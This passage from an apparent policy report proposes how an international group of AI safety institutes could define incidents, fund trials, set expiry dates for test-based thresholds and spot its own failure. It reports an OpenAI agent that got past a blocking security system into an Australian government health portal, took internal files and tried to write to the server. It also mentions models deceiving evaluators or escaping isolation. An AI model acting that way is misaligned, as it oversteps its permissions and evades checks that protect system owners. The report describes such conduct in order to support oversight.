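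Secrecy also makes it easier to change a test after seeing the results. The group could prevent this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the annex, a short code calculated from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters it. The London participants favoured a similar technique for developers, who would lodge tamper-proof commitments about a model before releasing it. Because the fingerprint doesn't show whether the test is any good, the group should also ask two or three vetted scientists from outside the institutes to read the annex and state publicly whether the entry describes it fairly.

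### Money and staff

Running trials would cost more than writing definitions. A secretariat of five people, at an assumed $250,000 each including overheads, would cost $1.25 million a year. Two laboratory trials a year, each costing as much as Active Site's, would add $3.8 million. If all Network members paid equally, each would pay roughly $500,000 of the total of about $5 million.

Kenya is unlikely to pay as much as the US, so contributions would have to reflect members' means. Developers could pay too, but a company that disliked a verdict might threaten to stop. To guard against this, governments could pay the staff, and companies could pay for trials through a common fund, three years in advance and in proportion to revenue. The secretariat would choose which trials to run. A single election can also end a government's funding, so the group should be able to keep its entries up to date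 without its largest contributor, even if it has to run fewer trials.

### A first year

The group should define incidents before it defines red lines for biology or cyberattacks. The Paris signatories want to align how they classify incidents, and the US and China have agreed on an alert channel but have not said publicly what would trigger it. Classifying incidents also doesn't require forecasting what a model might do, because the incidents have already happened.

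The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describe different kinds of incident, and an agreed definition could settle which ones count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

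In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting medical data got into an Australian government health portal after a security system had blocked it. According to 陈, the agent obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. The same incident between the US and China would meet Triolo's trigger but probably not Chan's, since no serious damage is known.

The case also shows why an entry that requires reporting within a set period, such as 72 hours, must state when that period starts. OpenAI discovered the intrusion only in August and told Australia on 10 September. That was almost three months after the intrusion but at most a few weeks after its discovery.

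The draft entry might read, "An AI agent enters a computer system without its owner's permission, and no person instructed it to do so." This wording covers the Australian case but not a criminal who tells a model to attack a bank, which needs its own entry. It also works as a limit on behaviour, so the group would have a red line without having to measure any capability.

| Date (proposed) | Product | How to tell whether it is good enough |
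|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Published mandate, voting rule, members and their interests | At least eight Network members sign it |
| March 2027 | Inventory of existing definitions, with versions and dates | Each developer or government confirms its own wording |
| May 2027 | Entry on unauthorised access by agents | Institutes working separately classify 20 past and invented incidents the same way |
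| July 2027 | Joint test of one model on one cyber range | The institutes can explain any difference in their results |
| September 2027 | Cyber entry with a test and a recommended level | The entry names the current models that cross the level |
| November 2027 | Biology entry, with a provisional level if the evidence is still weak | The entry includes a rule for inconclusive trials |
| December 2027 | First annual review, including a list of terms the group failed to define | Members renew, amend or withdraw every entry |

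The schedule is tight. If it slips, the group should postpone the biology entry before dropping the joint test, since a level is of little use while institutes can't explain why their measurements differ. The first year covers loss of control only in the entry on agents, because there is still too little agreement about what to measure.

### Expiry dates and early review

A definition that depends on a test needs an expiry date, because tests quickly become too easy for new models. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Hacking and biology tests may remain useful for a longer or shorter time, but few people expected this one to be saturated so soon.

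If a working group had chosen a test like this when it first appeared, spent six months agreeing on an entry and adopted it for a year, the entry would have expired in January 2027, four months after the test stopped being useful. If the entry had lasted six months instead, the group would have reviewed it in July 2026 and probably renewed it, two months before the test saturated. The group therefore needs both short-lived entries and a way to reopen them early. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which is long enough for four such tests to saturate one after another.

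Early review should begin automatically when one of these things happens:

- A model passes half of the maximum score on the test.
- Two institutes reach opposite verdicts on the same version of a model.
- A serious incident occurs that the entry fails to cover.
- A developer or legislature changes wording that the entry relies on.

Starting at half the maximum score gives the group time to find a replacement. If the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 had risen steadily, it would have reached 50% about seven months after launch, leaving another seven months to build and check a harder test. Scores often jump when a new model comes out, so the group could have much less time.

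Members also have to decide what happens if they can't agree to renew an entry. If an entry lapsed as soon as it expired, a government that found it inconvenient could remove it by delaying renewal. If it stayed fully in force, institutes could keep clearing dangerous models with an outdated test. As a compromise, institutes could still use an expired entry to show that a model has crossed the level, but not to show that a model is safe. This would give developers a reason to want a prompt renewal. A cautious government might delay renewal to stop models from being cleared, so this arrangement should also end after a further six months.

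A term such as "uplift" need not expire, because it can keep its meaning for years while the level, the test and the baseline change. Each version should have a number and stay available, as outdated terms do in MedDRA.

### When developers and governments rewrite their thresholds

An inventory goes out of date even faster than the tests, because governments and developers keep revising their texts. By September 2026, China had published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which 郑 describes as covering models that obtain resources without permission, deceive evaluators or break out of isolation. A drafter using the September 2025 version could miss terms directly relevant to loss of control.

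The working group could ask developers to give 30 days' notice of any change and to say whether they think it makes a threshold stricter, looser or merely clearer. The group shouldn't rely on their answer, so the secretariat could apply the old and new wording to the same set of hypothetical models and publish every case in which the verdict changed. This comparison would have flagged the changed severity requirement in Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons, a revision the company called a clarification.

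A developer that sees a worrying test result could rewrite its threshold before announcing a verdict. Institutes should therefore judge each model by the version of the developer's threshold in force when testing began, and report separately what any newer version would imply. The common floor should stay the same when a developer loosens its own threshold.

### Signs of failure

Vague compromise wording is the easiest failure to spot. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that had never allowed an outside evaluation could claim to comply. To catch this, the secretariat should ask every institute to judge the same 20 cases before members vote on an entry. If the institutes all like the text but disagree on more than two or three cases,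 they don't agree on what it means.

A level that no current model reaches is harder to judge. It may be a sensible early warning, or members may have set it high enough to inconvenience nobody. The group should compare it with developers' own decisions. If OpenAI and Anthropic both treat their latest models as over their own thresholds for a danger, but none of those models reaches the common level, that level is probably too high. Members should then lower it or explain in the entry what the developers have got wrong.

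An entry can also be precise and well placed but go unused. Once a year, the secretariat should count how often institutes, developers, legislators and purchasing officials have cited each entry. It should start with the institutes' own test reports, since others are unlikely to use a definition that the institutes themselves avoid. An entry that no one outside the group has cited after two years should be removed, unless it concerns an emergency that hasn't happened.

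A change in who attends is another warning sign. If the American center sends junior staff, or developers stop sending the people who run their tests, the group may keep publishing entries long after it has lost the knowledge needed to write them. Standing bodies rarely recommend their own closure, so the mandate should end after three years unless at least eight members vote to renew it.
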